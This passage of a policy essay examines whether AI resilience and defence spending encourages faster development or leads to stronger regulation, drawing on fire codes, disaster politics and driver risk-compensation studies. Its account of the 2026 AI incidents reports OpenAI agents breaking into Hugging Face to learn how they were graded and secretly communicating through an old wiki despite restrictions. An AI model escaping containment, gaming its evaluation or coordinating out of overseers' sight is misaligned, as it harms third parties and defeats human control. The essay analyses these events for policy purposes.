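Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience policies into four groups. The first protects institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press. The second builds expertise and transparency, and the third consists of specific defences and early-warning systems. They call these three groups "no regret" policies because they expect the policies to help whatever AI turns out to be. The fourth group includes releasing models openly and spreading regulation across several competing bodies. They concede that these measures could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, but still recommend pursuing them cautiously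 and being ready to change course.

Resilience measures may not fully deserve the "no regret" label. A vaccine stockpile does no harm by itself, but a government could regret building one if it led AI developers to speed up and that speed made AI takeover more likely. Narayanan and Kapoor can set this concern aside only because they think the pace of development matters little and catastrophic misalignment is a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero.

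Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge a practical weakness in this approach. Hardening a country needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and the US federal government is poor at all of these. A president can restrict AI companies almost alone, and the companies bear most of the cost. They think this explains why governments find restrictions more tempting than resilience. It also means that a country could relax its restrictions in expectation of defences that are never built.

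### Money for protection, and what it is meant to allow

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the AI developer OpenAI, has made the largest philanthropic commitment to this approach. In *Resilience in the age of AI* (2026), OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba described the foundation's programme and the four areas it would start with.

- **Biology.** The foundation wants defences that work against any pathogen, such as protective equipment, cleaner indoor air and early detection of outbreaks.
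- **Cybersecurity.** Large companies can pay for their own protection, so the money will go mainly to important organisations that can't.
- **Model safety.** This covers independent testing and research on keeping AI systems truthful and under human control.
- **Young people.** The foundation will begin by paying for independent research on how AI affects learning, relationships and development.

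When Zaremba wrote, the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants. It had also pledged $25 billion "in the years ahead", to be split between AI resilience and a separate programme on life sciences and curing disease. Zaremba doesn't say how the foundation will divide it. The $130 million is about 0.5 per cent of the pledge. Some of the grant money will go to model safety, which isn't hardening because it changes the AI systems themselves.

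Zaremba compares AI with fire and electricity. Fire burned down cities until people built hydrant networks and fire departments, and early electrical wiring killed workers and bystanders until engineers developed insulation, circuit breakers and common standards. These protections led people to use both technologies more widely, which Zaremba considers the achievement. Electricity is now so safe that a child can switch on a light. He wants society's ability to harness AI to grow as fast as AI does. Making fire safe took millennia and making electricity safe took decades, but he thinks society has only years to do the same for AI. He doesn't consider whether developers might offset some of the protection by moving faster, although the foundation's own company is among those that could.

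### Resilience as a competitive advantage

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), RAND researcher Brian Jackson addresses governments that want to beat their rivals. He expects AI accidents to become routine as companies connect unpredictable agents to complicated systems. A country that develops advanced AI first will then start to gain benefits and suffer losses from accidents at the same time. The net benefit is what matters in the long run, so a country that develops the technology later could still gain more from using it.

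Jackson illustrates this with a runner-up whose losses from accidents and misuse are 5% lower than the leader's. Suppose AI is worth 100 units a year to each of two countries, and the leader loses 98 of them. The second country starts five years later and loses 93.1. It gains 6.9 units a year against the leader's 2, and overtakes the leader about two years after starting. But if the leader lost only 20 units a year, the same 5% would be worth one unit a year, and the second country would need four centuries to catch up. Resilience therefore decides the contest mainly when AI does almost as much harm as good, and Jackson agrees that it matters less in futures where AI does less harm.

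Many of the measures he proposes are ordinary good practice. Companies would cap how quickly an AI agent can place orders, so a mistake produces ten unwanted deliveries instead of thousands. Power and water companies would keep a way to run their systems without AI, and data centre operators would learn to shut off one customer's misbehaving system without cutting off everyone else's.

Jackson worries that one firm's careless use of AI will harm others connected to it, and he wants liability and insurance rules that reward firms for becoming more resilient. He also suggests learning from terrorism insurance after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when the US government agreed to cover part of the largest losses. But he never discusses moral hazard or risk compensation, the possibility that protected firms or countries would take more risks.

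In his conclusion, Jackson presents faster development as a benefit of resilience. Because these measures hedge against the dangers of advanced AI, he writes, "they support national racing to increasingly advanced AI capability." Someone worried about AI takeover could read the same sentence as a warning. Racing does the most harm in extreme cases such as human extinction, which Jackson sets aside to study the futures in between, though he says this is no reason to ignore them.

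Jackson's argument could also slow the race. The labs in Gan's model hurry mainly because of the prize for arriving first. A government that believed Jackson would expect a smaller prize, since a well-prepared latecomer might overtake the winner. It could let a rival go first and learn from the rival's accidents. Whether resilience encourages racing thus depends partly on whether leaders see it as protection while they race or as a reason not to race.

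### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, shares the enthusiasm for defence but takes the danger of superintelligence more seriously. His *d/acc* (2025) explains defensive acceleration, the idea that people should speed up technologies that favour defenders over attackers without concentrating power. He imagines a pandemic in 2042 that fades within two months because most buildings filter their air and pocket devices detect the virus. Buterin thinks democracies do best when defence is easy, because frightened people otherwise turn to a strong protector.

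The criticism Buterin found most compelling was that superintelligence may be only about six years away, in which case society can't rely on building good defences in time and must also slow the dangerous work. He supports legal liability, including for the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks to do catastrophic harm. That rule would penalise poor security, so it would encourage owners to secure their equipment without making anyone feel safe enough to be careless. If liability proved too weak, he would want, as well as strong defences, the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. For example, large AI chips might stop working unless three international bodies approved their use every week. He thinks a year or two gained at a critical moment could be worth far more than the same time now.

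### Two ways to judge the result

Aviation shows why the two sides can agree on the facts and still disagree about protection. Higgins reports in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* that about 185,000 people have died in civil aviation accidents. Early safety improvements probably added to that number by persuading people to fly, as in Trammell's example, but hardly anyone thinks those improvements were a mistake.

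Suppose that at first one flight in 1,000 crashes, each flight carries one traveller, and only 1,000 people a year think the trip is worth the risk. Engineers then make flying ten times safer, and 50,000 people a year fly. Each death counts as a loss of 10,000 units. The average trip is worth 15 units when 1,000 people fly and 4 units when 50,000 do, because many of the new travellers have less pressing reasons to go.

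| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a flight crashes | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Flights a year | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Expected deaths a year | 1 | 5 |
| Benefit of the trips minus loss from deaths | 5,000 | 150,000 |
| Chance of a year with no crash | 37% | 0.7% |

Deaths rise fivefold, an offset ratio of 5.4, but the net benefit is thirty times larger, so the safety work was a great success in terms of total welfare. However, if the first crash of any aeroplane killed everyone on Earth, only the last row would matter, and the same safety work would have cut humanity's chance of surviving the year from 37% to less than 1%.

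The sum also relies on travellers bearing their own risk. Each has decided that the trip is worth it, so more trips make people better off on average. But much of the harm from AI falls on people other than its users, so wider use can take society into the dangerous valley. *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026) argues that competition is already pushing organisations to adopt AI before they can control it. More protection could add to that pressure and lead to some extra use that nobody freely judged worthwhile.

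Zaremba and Jackson both judge AI by its benefits minus its harms. Many people outside the field seem to apply a different test, a limit on the acceptable chance of disaster that doesn't loosen as the benefits grow. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 94% of Australians expect AI to meet aviation safety standards, while experts' assessments put current AI development at 4,000 times riskier.

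Narayanan and Kapoor reject both calculations. Insurers can price car accidents because there have been millions of them, but nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that do some good, or at least no harm, even if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. This rule is sensible when nobody trusts the estimates. But it also applies to wider use of AI, which satisfies it only if people can survive the worst consequences.

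Aviation got past its dangerous early period. Between 2005 and 2023 the worldwide accident rate fell from 4.4 to 1.9 per million departures, and annual deaths in commercial accidents fell from 824 to 72, according to IFLScience. Ma (2025) cites a study in which the risk of flying halves roughly every decade. MIT News credits the improvement to collision-avoidance systems, extensive training and rigorous safety agencies. In 2018–2022 the countries with the worst records still had 36.5 times as many deaths per passenger boarding as those with the best, so safety didn't spread automatically with the aeroplanes.

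### Disasters that leave no second chance

The main objection also comes from this history. Flying became safe because investigators studied each crash and airlines changed their procedures before the next one. Cities rebuilt after fires. Jackson's marathon analogy assumes that runners who stumble can stay in the race. But after an AI takeover, people couldn't regain control and apply what they had learned.

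Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that organisations don't hand important decisions to an untested system, so an AI that took instructions too literally or broke rules would fail in a minor role first. People could use other AI systems to help catch one that tried to deceive them. Hardened infrastructure would limit a misaligned system just as it limits a human attacker.

In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating the hacking skills of AI agents when hundreds of them got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how the evaluation was grading them. Other OpenAI agents under evaluation used an old wiki to communicate with one another despite restrictions. Nobody had deployed these systems in the ordinary sense, so cautious customers and sector regulators had no chance to slow them down.

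In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) replied to the safety community's alarm in September. They conceded that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is building and testing a model, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking.

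Kapoor and Narayanan still think the incidents support their continuity hypothesis, the view that dangerous behaviour will become visible while it is still fairly harmless. The agents were bad at covering their tracks and came nowhere near causing serious harm, and the public reaction was fierce. Known methods of control, the technical and organisational means of keeping agents within limits whatever their goals, would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. Kapoor and Narayanan want more money for control, and they want companies to be liable for what their agents do. They would also defend against specific dangers, starting with cyberattacks, and they see standards for how AI companies govern themselves as a key way to pace frontier AI development.

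The incidents don't settle the matter, because people who fear takeover also expect early agents to be clumsy. They worry that later agents will learn to conceal their plans, and a well-hidden failure wouldn't appear on any list of incidents. The reply is more persuasive as a plan for the next few years than as a reason to think every serious failure will give a warning.

It also gives up part of the original case. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor could say that faster progress in AI methods mattered little, because the danger came with deployment. They now say they are cautiously optimistic that control can keep up with AI's growing capabilities, given enough investment and the right policies. If control has to keep up, the pace of development matters, because faster progress leaves control researchers less time.

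## The case that resilience investment leads to stronger regulation

If the pace of AI development matters, someone has to be able to set it, and few governments could today. They would need staff who can test a frontier model, records of what has gone wrong, an office that takes responsibility for the problem, and allies outside government who want regulation. Some people expect resilience programmes to produce all of these as by-products. If they are right, a country that began by protecting its hospitals from AI-assisted attacks would later regulate AI developers more tightly than it otherwise would, and the offset ratio could fall below zero.

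### Policies that create their own politics

A policy can create agencies, skills and interest groups that shape later policy, which political scientists call policy feedback. A standard example, from Theda Skocpol's 1992 history *Protecting Soldiers and Mothers*, is the pensions that the US government paid to Union veterans after the Civil War. When Congress made the early pensions more generous, veterans organised to demand better ones. Their main association gained members and set up a committee in Washington to lobby for pensions, while the Bureau of Pensions grew into one of the largest federal agencies.

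In *When Effect Becomes Cause*, Pierson (1993) reviewed the research on such effects and found many persuasive cases but few general rules about when to expect them. The argument about AI therefore depends on specific mechanisms, starting with staffing. A government that wants to know whether an AI agent could break into its power grid must hire people who can run the agent and interpret the results. Those people could later judge whether a developer's safety claims are true, which would be a large part of a regulator's work.

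Pierson cites a comparison of Sweden and Britain during the Great Depression. Sweden already had officials who ran public works, so it could move fairly easily to creating jobs through government spending. Britain had officials who ran unemployment insurance, and they were much better prepared to extend benefits than to start public works. Officials tend to do more of what they already know how to do, which supports the argument about AI but also limits it. A team that tests frontier models has many of the skills a licensing office would need, but the experience of a team that stores masks and generators mostly prepares it to expand the stockpile.

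Pierson considers the effect on officials' capacities the "least well established" of the forms of feedback he reviews. He expects it mainly where rules are intrusive and hard to enforce, because enforcing them takes specialised skills, which don't transfer between jobs as easily as general administrative skills do. Frontier AI fits that condition well, since an inspector might have to examine unreleased models inside a company.

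Resilience programmes can also produce incident data. August (2026), in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, describes auditing a university chatbot that was meant to answer general questions, such as those about the academic calendar, but had begun opening students' personal records, which it didn't need. The university's engineers noticed this in the access logs and fixed it, but nobody officially recorded the incident because no rule required it. August, a professional AI auditor, finds that most organisations keep no official records of such incidents. Legislators can't respond to near misses that nobody recorded, but a resilience programme could give them some data by collecting reports from hospitals and utilities.

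An agency with good data may then seek powers. Daniel Carpenter's *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001) explains how a few US agencies won powers that politicians hadn't planned to give them. Congress found these agencies hard to refuse because they were known for doing something nobody else could do and had supporters in many unconnected groups. One was the Agriculture Department's Bureau of Chemistry. Harvey Wiley, its chief from 1883, spent two decades analysing adulterated food without any general power to ban it. From 1902 he fed borax and other preservatives to young volunteers, whom newspapers called the "poison squad". Women's clubs, state chemists and some food manufacturers took up his cause. In 1906 Congress passed the Pure Food and Drug Act and gave the bureau a large part in enforcing it. Upton Sinclair's novel about Chicago's meatpacking plants, published as a book that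 year, also helped.

Optimists about today's AI institutes hope that an office without legal powers will similarly measure a danger for years, earn trust, and be ready when public anger peaks.

Hospitals, utilities and insurers could supply the outside support. Pierson notes that interest groups often form in response to a policy. AARP, the American lobby for older people, attracted members partly by selling insurance that filled gaps in public health cover. A hospital association that received money for backup systems might hire security specialists, who would soon notice that their members' losses depend on which models developers release. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) calls for safeguards for AI in critical infrastructure now, before problems become too expensive to fix. It cites the precedent of the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet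 and exposed themselves to cyberattacks they still struggle with.

But beneficiaries mostly ask for more of the benefit. Veterans wanted bigger pensions, and hospitals may want bigger grants. Hospitals have a reason to demand rules for developers only if those rules would protect them more cheaply or more reliably than another generator would. New rules also create opponents. The US regulations of the early 1970s covered many industries at once, and Pierson describes how companies with little else in common responded by forming or reviving joint lobbies such as the Business Roundtable.

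### Fire, wiring and the slow arrival of law

Zaremba uses hydrants and circuit breakers to show how protection lets people live with a dangerous technology. Their history is also the best test of whether protective expertise turns into law, because in the United States that expertise became law over most of a century.

In 1892 insurers considered refusing to cover the World's Columbian Exposition in Chicago, whose builders had run miles of untested wiring through buildings of plaster and jute. *Engineering Progress* (2016), the authorised history of Underwriters Laboratories, describes what followed. The fair's director strengthened the fire department and the water supply and accepted stricter inspections. The insurers brought in a young electrical engineer, William Merrill, to examine the wiring, and then issued the policies. In 1894 Merrill opened a testing laboratory above a Chicago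 fire station, with backing from insurers and some equipment makers. The laboratory ran 75 tests the following year on a budget of $3,000.

National rules for installing wiring safely soon followed, when the National Board of Fire Underwriters issued the first *National Electrical Code* in 1897. Its drafters sent it to 1,200 people in the United States and Europe for comment before delegates from insurance, electrical and architectural associations agreed on it, according to Electrical Contractor's *125 and Counting*. In 1911 the National Fire Protection Association, which writes fire-safety standards, took over the code while Merrill was the association's president.

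All the mechanisms appear in this story. Merrill's laboratory trained a specialised staff, which grew to more than 300 by 1922. Its journal printed reports of electrical fires and deaths alongside technical news, and the fire association used the laboratory's test data in its codes. Insurers were the organised beneficiaries. From 1906 the laboratory also let manufacturers put its label on products that passed its tests, and by 1923 it was issuing 50 million labels a month, up from 50 million a year in 1915.

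Yet most of this was voluntary, and legislators were slow to catch up. Fifty years after the first electrical code, President Truman called a national conference on fire prevention. The conference's *Report of the Committee on Laws and Law Enforcement* (1947) counted 16,220 US municipalities, fewer than 2,000 of which had a building code. Many of the others were small towns, but some must have been cities of over 5,000 people, since there were more than 2,000 such cities and many of the existing codes belonged to smaller places. Old codes were also common. In New York State, 68 of the 175 in force were more than 20 years old.

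The delay had practical causes. A city that adopted a model code usually had to print all of it in the local newspapers, which could cost thousands of dollars. If it instead passed a short ordinance that referred to the code, a court might object that it had handed its lawmaking power to a private organisation. Many cities also had no official trained to notice when a clause favoured one industry's materials, and the committee called many privately written codes "suspect" for this reason.

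Disasters often ended the deadlock. The committee complained that too many cities had adopted codes in haste after great fires. Massachusetts handled this better than most. After the Cocoanut Grove nightclub in Boston burned in 1942, a state commission found that 257 towns had no provision for inspecting buildings and that small towns could hardly draft a code themselves. The state then had a board of experts write one, free, for any town that asked. A town could adopt it by a vote and avoid the expense of printing it. If the town later failed to request necessary revisions, the board could make them itself.

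In Massachusetts, expertise made regulation easier, but the fire was the reason for it. Something similar happened nationally in 1970, when Congress let the Labor Department turn existing consensus standards into federal workplace rules without the usual procedure. The standards the department adopted the next year included the National Electrical Code. The code otherwise has no legal force until a state or local government adopts it. ESFI's *National Electrical Code*, from an electrical safety foundation, reports that all 50 states have done so, while IEEE's *National electric code*, from the engineers' association, reports that the great majority have.

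This history supports a modest version of the claim. Because of decades of voluntary work, legislators who wanted rules could adopt good ones quickly. The history doesn't show that the voluntary work made them want rules, and some cities may have delayed legislation because insurers were already inspecting buildings.

AI also lacks a close equivalent of the fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned and could refuse to cover a building. Their interest made the laboratory's approval valuable. By 1917 manufacturers were paying for tests whether or not their products passed, and only about half passed. A testing body can fail that many customers only if it depends less on their fees than they do on its approval.

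The laboratory also measured the danger its backers cared about. In its first official report, in 1894, it found that an asbestos paper was fireproof, though a poor electrical insulator. According to the company's own history, fire-prevention experts, including its staff, helped make asbestos popular in homes and schools. People later learned that breathing asbestos fibres could kill. An AI institute that becomes expert in cyberattacks could similarly help a government write excellent rules about hacking but few about AI takeover.

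### Do voters reward preparedness?

Organised beneficiaries are more useful to a programme if politicians can win votes by serving them. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether they can. They combined US county records of federal disaster spending and of storm, flood and fire damage with results from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004. They separated relief, which is spending after a disaster, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, which is spending beforehand, such as flood control. They compared each county with itself over time, allowing for the national swing in each election, to see whether the president's party did better when the government had spent more there.

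Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 a head increased the party's share of the county's vote by about 0.77 percentage points, or one extra vote for about every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes, although Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar of it prevented about $7 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 in the long run. At the long-run average rate, spending $27,000 on preparedness would prevent roughly $400,000 of damage.

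Between 1985 and 2004 the US government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness. Relief spending rose from $5 per person in the three years before the 1988 election to $68 in the three years before the 2004 election. Over the same period preparedness spending fell from $1.41 to $0.53 per person, excluding a new firefighting grant programme that mostly concerned terrorism. Staff at FEMA, the federal disaster agency, told Healy and Malhotra that the emphasis had shifted partly because critics of the response to an earthquake and a hurricane had focused on poor help for victims. An agency that has to defend its mission may therefore concentrate on the part the public notices.

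This weakens the case that voters will demand more AI resilience, let alone regulation. Voters rewarded relief only when it was paid directly to individuals. Relief with shared benefits, such as clearing debris, won no detectable support. Most AI resilience also provides shared benefits rather than direct payments, as when a water company patches its software.

The finding applies less to hospitals and utilities, which influence policy more through lobbying than through votes. It also does not show that people oppose preparedness. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) found that most Americans would put prevention ahead of relief, so voters may not hear about prevention when it happens.

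Regulation may also be easier to pass than a preparedness budget. A city council that adopts a fire code puts most of the cost on builders and owners, while it has to pay for a flood wall with public funds. Safety rules for AI would also put most of the cost on developers, though that would give them a strong reason to fight the rules.

### What the AI institutes have built so far

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It tests frontier models, sometimes before release, under voluntary agreements with developers. At its launch, ministers said it wasn't a regulator and wouldn't decide what regulation should be.

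In July 2024 a new government promised to place requirements on the companies developing the most powerful models. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said legislation would make the voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the institute into a more independent body. By the end of 2025 the government had introduced no such bill. Testing had given ministers something specific to put in a law, much as the electrical code did for American cities, but that wasn't enough to get a law passed.

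In the United States, a legal duty came before most of the government's testing capacity. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety-test results to the government, and the Commerce Department set up its own AI Safety Institute soon afterwards. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The institute survived, but that June the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and made it the industry's main government contact for testing, through voluntary agreements. The department also told it to guard against burdensome regulation by other countries. The government kept its testing expertise after the legal duty ended, but a cabinet secretary could redirect that expertise with an announcement. The two-year-old institute had few allies who would object, whereas Wiley's bureau had them across the country by 1906.

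State legislatures went further. California's governor vetoed a broad AI safety bill in 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice. In September 2025 he signed a narrower law that requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which also plans for earthquakes and wildfires. New York's governor signed a law with a 72-hour reporting deadline in December 2025, and agreed to put the new oversight office in the department that supervises banks and insurers.

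Neither law grew out of a defence programme. Legislators created the capacity by passing a rule, which is the reverse of the order the feedback argument predicts. Feedback could still begin with these laws. An emergency agency that reads such reports for several years might conclude that it needs the power to inspect, and its experience with other disasters would make the request credible. Much depends on which incidents are reported to it. California's definition of a critical incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, so many near misses will go unreported. August notes that the European Union's duty to report serious incidents with high-risk AI systems doesn't apply until December 2027 and wouldn't cover a near miss that harmed nobody.

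The incidents of summer 2026 show how much regulators can miss. According to August, OpenAI staff had seen warning signs for weeks before outsiders learned that the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face. She proposes that developers register frontier models before deployment, report incidents by a fixed legal deadline, and let independent auditors examine their testing environments as well as their released products. Auditing testing environments matters for preventing AI takeover because rules that grow out of protecting hospitals or power stations will cover the AI used there, but a dangerous system might never leave the developer's own computers.

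August stresses that none of these measures calls for anyone to slow down. Regulation could therefore become stronger, in that governments would know much more, while developers go as fast as before. This knowledge would reduce the risk from speed only if somebody used it to delay a training run or a release.

### How defence could replace regulation

An AI institute without legal powers depends on the companies whose models it tests. The companies decide which models it sees, how early it sees them and what access it gets, and they can hire away its staff. Pierson describes how an industry gains influence over policy when a government programme needs information and skilled people that the industry controls. Merrill's laboratory depended on manufacturers' fees, but the manufacturers wanted its label. A developer that dislikes an AI institute's findings can cooperate less next time and still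 sell its model.

Unstable budgets are another weakness. American preparedness spending fell after 2000 even though disasters were still causing billions of dollars of damage a year, and Healy and Malhotra attribute the fall to a shift of attention towards terrorism. An AI institute could lose its funding just as easily after a few years without a visible disaster, and its specialists would have no trouble finding other work.

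The more serious worry is that legislators may treat the programme as their answer to the problem. The political scientist Andrea Campbell writes of "half solutions", policies that deal with part of a problem and so weaken the movement for a complete remedy. A minister who has just funded a testing institute can tell a worried parliament that the government is acting, and an AI regulation bill can then be delayed another year without anyone voting against it. Pierson observes that established policies often make the alternatives seem unrealistic, so people stop debating them.

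How much a country loses this way depends on what it would have done otherwise. Pendleton and colleagues mention the "antiregulation reflexes" of the United States. If Congress was never going to pass strict rules, a defence programme can't replace them, and any staff and data it produces are a gain. Britain, where a government had already promised a law, could lose more if a successful voluntary institute took that law's place.

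### Telling the two stories apart

The two accounts predict different events, but both fit what has happened so far, because a government can build expertise for years before using it either to regulate or as an excuse not to.

| What to watch | If defence leads to regulation | If defence replaces regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Debates on AI bills | Sponsors cite the institute's tests and incident reports | Opponents cite the institute as proof that no law is needed |
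| Text of new laws | Legislators copy the institute's tests and thresholds | Legislators exempt companies that have voluntary agreements |
| Aftermath of a serious incident | The institute gains legal powers | The institute gains money only |
| A worrying test result | The developer has to delay or change the release | The release goes ahead and others strengthen their defences |
| Staff who leave | Many join regulators | Most join the companies they tested |

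Comparing countries would mislead, because a country that fears AI will probably both fund defences and pass laws, even if neither affects the other. A better study would compare places where funding was decided almost by chance. For example, if a national government scored applications for resilience grants, researchers could compare the regions that just qualified with those that just missed, and see which passed stricter AI rules over the following years.

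Studies of how defence programmes affect regulation would need to run for a long time. A minister can use a new institute as an excuse not to regulate within months, whereas Wiley worked for 23 years before Congress acted. Early results will therefore tend to make defence programmes look worse for regulation than they turn out to be.

For AI takeover, the delay in regulation could matter more than the eventual result. Suppose the risk of takeover is 2% a year, and that without a defence programme a country would pass a mediocre law after three years that cuts it to 1.5%. With the programme, ministers feel less pressure and wait five years, but their expert staff then write a law that cuts the risk to 1%. Over the first six years, the programme raises the total risk from about 10.5% to 11%. The better law makes up for the delay by the end of year seven, and over ten years the programme lowers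 the total from about 16.5% to 15%.

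## How much people offset protection on roads, in sport and in health

Whether a defence programme is worthwhile in examples like this one depends on how much more risk people take when they feel safer. Researchers have measured this mostly in drivers, because governments count road deaths carefully and have changed the safety of cars many times.

### Peltzman's full offset

In the 1960s the US government began to require seat belts, padded dashboards, dual brakes and steering columns that absorb the energy of a crash. The economist Sam Peltzman (1975) argued in *Regulation of Automobile Safety* and a companion journal article that drivers had responded by taking more risks. Using data from before the rules, he estimated how death rates varied with income, alcohol, speed, the number of young drivers and other factors. He then projected the death rate without the rules up to 1972 and found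 that the actual rate was no lower. He also found that deaths had shifted from drivers to pedestrians and that accidents that damaged only property had become more common.

Peltzman argued that drivers trade safety against what he called driving intensity, meaning speed, thrills and general recklessness. A safer car makes intense driving less dangerous, so drivers do more of it. His theory doesn't determine how much more, and he estimated the full offset, a ratio of about 1, from his data.

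Other researchers soon criticised the data. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, called the conclusions unwarranted, and the model predicted death rates poorly even for years before the rules existed. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, extended the period to 1981 and accounted for changes such as lighter cars and more lorries. They found some extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far fewer than the lives saved inside cars. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with better data and found little or no offset.

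In a later interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (Peltzman and Strong), Peltzman calls his study "a primitive piece of work" and says he would ask an undergraduate who submitted it today to redo it. He still defends the theory, and says his critics dispute only the size of the response.

The Canadian psychologist Gerald Wilde went further than Peltzman. In his theory of risk homeostasis, drivers regulate risk as a thermostat regulates temperature. Each driver has a target level of risk, keeps checking how dangerous the road feels, and speeds up or slows down until the two match. Under this theory, better cars and roads make no lasting difference, and the offset ratio is always close to 1 unless something changes the target, such as a reward for driving without accidents.

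Wilde's favourite example was Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Road deaths fell sharply, then returned to their earlier level within about two years. Drivers evidently took more care while the roads felt strange. This shows that people respond to perceived danger, which Peltzman's critics could accept too, but not that they always return to a fixed level of risk. Road deaths per person in the United States fell by more than half between the 1960s and 2012, so Wilde would have to say that Americans had come to want less risk. Without a way to measure the target level of risk, the theory can fit almost any trend, and Vrolix (2006), in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, notes the common objection that Wilde never explained how to measure it.

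### Seat-belt laws

Estimates of how many lives seat belts should save come largely from crash tests, which suggested that belts cut the risk of a fatal accident by about 45%. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, argue that neither crash tests nor police reports can measure the true effect of belts on the road. Crash tests have no driver who might speed up, and police reports leave out drivers who avoided a collision by being careful, who are also more likely to wear belts. If crash tests overstate the benefit for any reason, the smaller benefit on real roads will look like risk compensation.

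In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), Cohen and Einav found a way to separate the two. Belts don't protect pedestrians or cyclists, so if belted drivers become reckless, more pedestrians and cyclists should die. They collected data on deaths and belt use in every US state from 1983 to 1997, when nearly all the states passed belt laws at different times, and looked at what happened when a law raised belt use.

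Deaths inside cars fell, and deaths outside them did not change significantly. Some earlier researchers, including Garbacz in his later work, had found that places with more belt use had more deaths. Cohen and Einav think these researchers had the causation backwards, since people are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous. Making the same comparison, they reproduced some of the earlier results, but the effect disappeared when they considered only the changes in belt use caused by the laws.

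The laws still saved fewer lives than the government expected. Cohen and Einav estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, which is 46% to 73% below the official estimate of 5,536. Reckless driving could explain some of the gap if belted drivers took risks that mainly endangered themselves, such as speeding on empty rural roads, since those risks would not show up in the comparison with pedestrians. An official estimate that was too high would explain the gap equally well.

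Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis with data up to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt cut deaths inside cars by 5–9%. Most of their calculations again showed no rise in deaths outside cars. A few showed a rise, mainly those that gave more weight to populous states.

Some evidence suggests that people drive less carefully when they wear seat belts. After Britain made belts compulsory in 1983, Andrew Harvey and James Durbin found 23% fewer casualties among car drivers, but 7.8% more deaths among pedestrians and 13.4% more among cyclists. They were cautious about the cause, because changes that follow one law in one country could easily be coincidence. In a Dutch motorway experiment, people who didn't normally wear belts drove faster when the researcher made them wear one. But when a law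 in Newfoundland raised belt use from 16% to 77%, drivers there changed their habits no more than drivers in Nova Scotia, which had no such law. The one exception was that Newfoundland drivers slowed down on expressways.

### Anti-lock brakes

The clearest case of a large offset on ordinary roads comes from Munich. Anti-lock brakes stop the wheels from locking, so a driver can still steer while braking hard on a slippery road. These brakes had done very well on test tracks, and one analysis of past crashes predicted that fitting them to every German car would prevent 10–15% of severe crashes.

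In *Improved safety through improved technical measures?*, Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994) randomly assigned taxi drivers to cabs with or without anti-lock brakes, so cautious drivers could not choose the safer cars. From 1981 to 1983, the cabs with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents than the others, but the difference could have been due to chance. Later observations showed that drivers of the cabs with anti-lock brakes went faster, cornered more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and had more near-collisions.

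These figures give an offset ratio of about 1. Data from one taxi fleet can't rule out a benefit of a few per cent, but the changes in driving make it hard to attribute the result to chance. Researchers in Oslo saw similar behaviour among taxi drivers heading to the airport. Those with anti-lock brakes followed the car in front by an average of 2.2 seconds, compared with 2.8 seconds for those without.

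A protection can also lose some of its benefit by moving harm to other people, even if nobody behaves differently. A study of crashes in five US states found that on wet roads, cars with anti-lock brakes were 32% less likely to hit the car in front but 30% more likely to be hit from behind. The car behind probably had ordinary brakes and couldn't stop as quickly.

Drivers responded much more to better brakes than to seat belts. Several researchers reviewed by Vrolix think this is because better brakes make a crash less likely, whereas belts and airbags make it less harmful. Drivers feel the brakes working at every wet junction and quickly learn how much later they can brake, but they notice no effect from a belt until they crash. The evidence on airbags is more mixed. Some insurance data suggest that drivers with airbags had more accidents, but the Oslo researchers also found less compensation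 for airbags than for brakes.

### Racing drivers

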